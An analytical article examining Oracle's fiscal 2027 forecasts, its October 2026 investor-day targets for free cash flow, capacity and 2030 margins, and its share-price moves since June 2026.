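Oracle beat the middle of its first-quarter earnings range by 18 cents but raised its full-year forecast by only five cents, so it now expects about 13 cents less from the other three quarters than its June forecasts implied. Oracle may simply be cautious, or it may expect depreciation to rise faster as it opens data centers.

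Oracle forecast that revenue in the quarter to November would grow 30% to 34%, to about $20.9 billion to $21.5 billion, and that earnings would be $1.85 to $1.93 a share. If it hits the midpoint of both ranges, second-half revenue would have to grow 36% for the full year to reach $90 billion. Second-half earnings per share would have to grow only about 12%, not counting last year's investment gains. The revenue forecast is harder to meet, and it depends on Oracle opening data centers on time.

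### The October investor day

On the September call, managers declined to say when free cash flow would turn positive. They answered that question on 28 October at an investor day in Las Vegas.

| | Oracle's plan on 28 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capex | Peaks in fiscal 2027 and 2028, then falls in fiscal 2029 |
| Free cash flow | Positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029 |
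| Capacity | More than 10 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2028 |
| Fiscal 2027 | At least $90 billion of revenue and $8.10 a share, both unchanged |
| Fiscal 2030 revenue | At least $225 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 earnings | At least $21 a share |
| Fiscal 2030 non-GAAP operating margin | At least 40% |

These figures come from Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026) and *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Oracle set its $20 billion limit on new fundraising the same day. Its 2030 revenue and earnings targets were the same as a year earlier, although some analysts had hoped for higher ones.

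The cash-flow forecast was the main news. *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reported that analysts had expected free cash flow to be negative even in fiscal 2029. Anurag Rana, an analyst quoted by 财联社, thought the plan could ease fears that spending would stay high beyond the next two years. *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (Ehsan, 2026) questioned whether the math worked.

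Oracle could have $30 billion left after capital spending in fiscal 2029, but only if revenue grows as planned and capital spending falls sharply. Its October 2025 plan projected $185 billion of revenue that year, which would produce $74 billion of operating income at a 40% margin. Adding roughly $40 billion of depreciation and subtracting $22 billion for interest and tax gives about $92 billion of operating cash flow. To have $30 billion left, Oracle could make about $60 billion of capital investments, a third less than in fiscal 2027. If revenue were $20 billion lower at the same margin, the limit would be closer to $55 billion.

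The earlier date is also demanding. If capex in fiscal 2028 is about the same as in fiscal 2027, Oracle will spend around $46 billion in the second half of fiscal 2028, and its operations will have to bring in more than that. Two quarters like the one to August 2026 would bring in almost exactly $46 billion, but nearly half would be prepayments. Oracle therefore needs customers to keep paying in advance, or it needs about twice as much cash from other sources within its operations.

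Oracle also expects vendor financing to help. Under US accounting rules, when a company buys equipment on long-term credit from the seller, its later payments generally count as debt repayments, not capex. Oracle could therefore report positive free cash flow while still paying for equipment it bought earlier, so anyone checking the target will need to look at those repayments too.

The capacity target seems consistent with the spending. Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts in the next couple of years, which would need about $217 billion of equipment at the $31 billion per gigawatt that Morningstar's figures imply. Two years of capex at the fiscal 2027 level would be $180 billion to $190 billion, and customers could cover the rest by supplying their own chips. But if Oracle started counting the 7 gigawatts in October 2026, it has to deliver about 1.1 gigawatts a quarter, well above the 850 megawatts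 it delivered in its best quarter so far.

### Can the operating margin stay above 40%?

Oracle's non-GAAP operating margin was 43% in fiscal 2026, so the 2030 target allows only a small decline even as low-margin AI infrastructure becomes most of the business. If infrastructure earns a gross margin of 35% and everything else earns 75%, as in the earlier example, Oracle's overall gross margin in fiscal 2030 would be about 45%.

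Research, sales and administration currently cost about $14.6 billion a year, excluding stock pay. If that amount did not rise, it would equal 6.5% of $225 billion in revenue, leaving an operating margin of about 39%. Infrastructure would need a gross margin of almost 37% to raise that operating margin to 40%. That is within Magouyrk's range of 30% to 40%, but the calculation depends on Oracle more than tripling its revenue without spending more on overheads.

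### The share price after June

Oracle's shares fell far more in the seven weeks after 11 June than on that day. Prices marked "about" are approximate or calculated from percentages.

| Date in 2026 | Price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $184 | First close after the June results |
| Late July | about $125 | S&P cut Oracle's credit rating that month |
| Early October | about $143 | Oracle had beaten its first-quarter forecasts |
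| 28 October, before the forecast | about $130 | – |
| 28 October, close | about $144 | Oracle dated its return to positive free cash flow |
| Last close before the November share sale | about $131 | – |
| 2 November | $116 | Price at which Oracle sold new shares |

On 28 October, Oracle's shares stayed near $130 until 2:20 p.m. New York time and then jumped, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value* (Prior, 2026). They rose as much as 14% and closed up 10.7%, adding about $40 billion to the company's market value. Oracle published no quarterly results that day, so the new plan was almost certainly the cause. Other cloud companies' shares rose too, so investors may have taken the plan as good news for the whole industry.

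Oracle's shares dropped 32% between 11 June and late July, before AI shares in general fell sharply that autumn, and were slightly higher at the end of October than in July. The autumn sell-off therefore explains little of Oracle's loss since June. Doubts about Oracle's own spending and debt better explain the summer decline. S&P's downgrade fits that view, though the shares could also have fallen for other reasons that month.

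The wider sell-off probably mattered more in October, when the shares fell from about $143 to $130 without new results from Oracle. The reason they lost almost all of the investor-day gain within days is less clear. The market was weak, but Oracle had also just told investors that it would sell another $10 billion of shares, and some investors may have sold ahead of that sale.

### The next results

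Oracle's spending can next be checked in its results for the quarter to November, which the company said were due on 14 December 2026. That date is provisional until Oracle issues its formal notice. It issued the notice for its September results eight days ahead.

Capex of $20 billion to $22 billion in that quarter would put Oracle back on course for its annual plan. If it spends $28 billion again, it will have used about 60% of the plan in half a year. To stay within $95 billion, Oracle would then have to cut spending to an average of about $19 billion a quarter, just as it prepares to open its next large sites.
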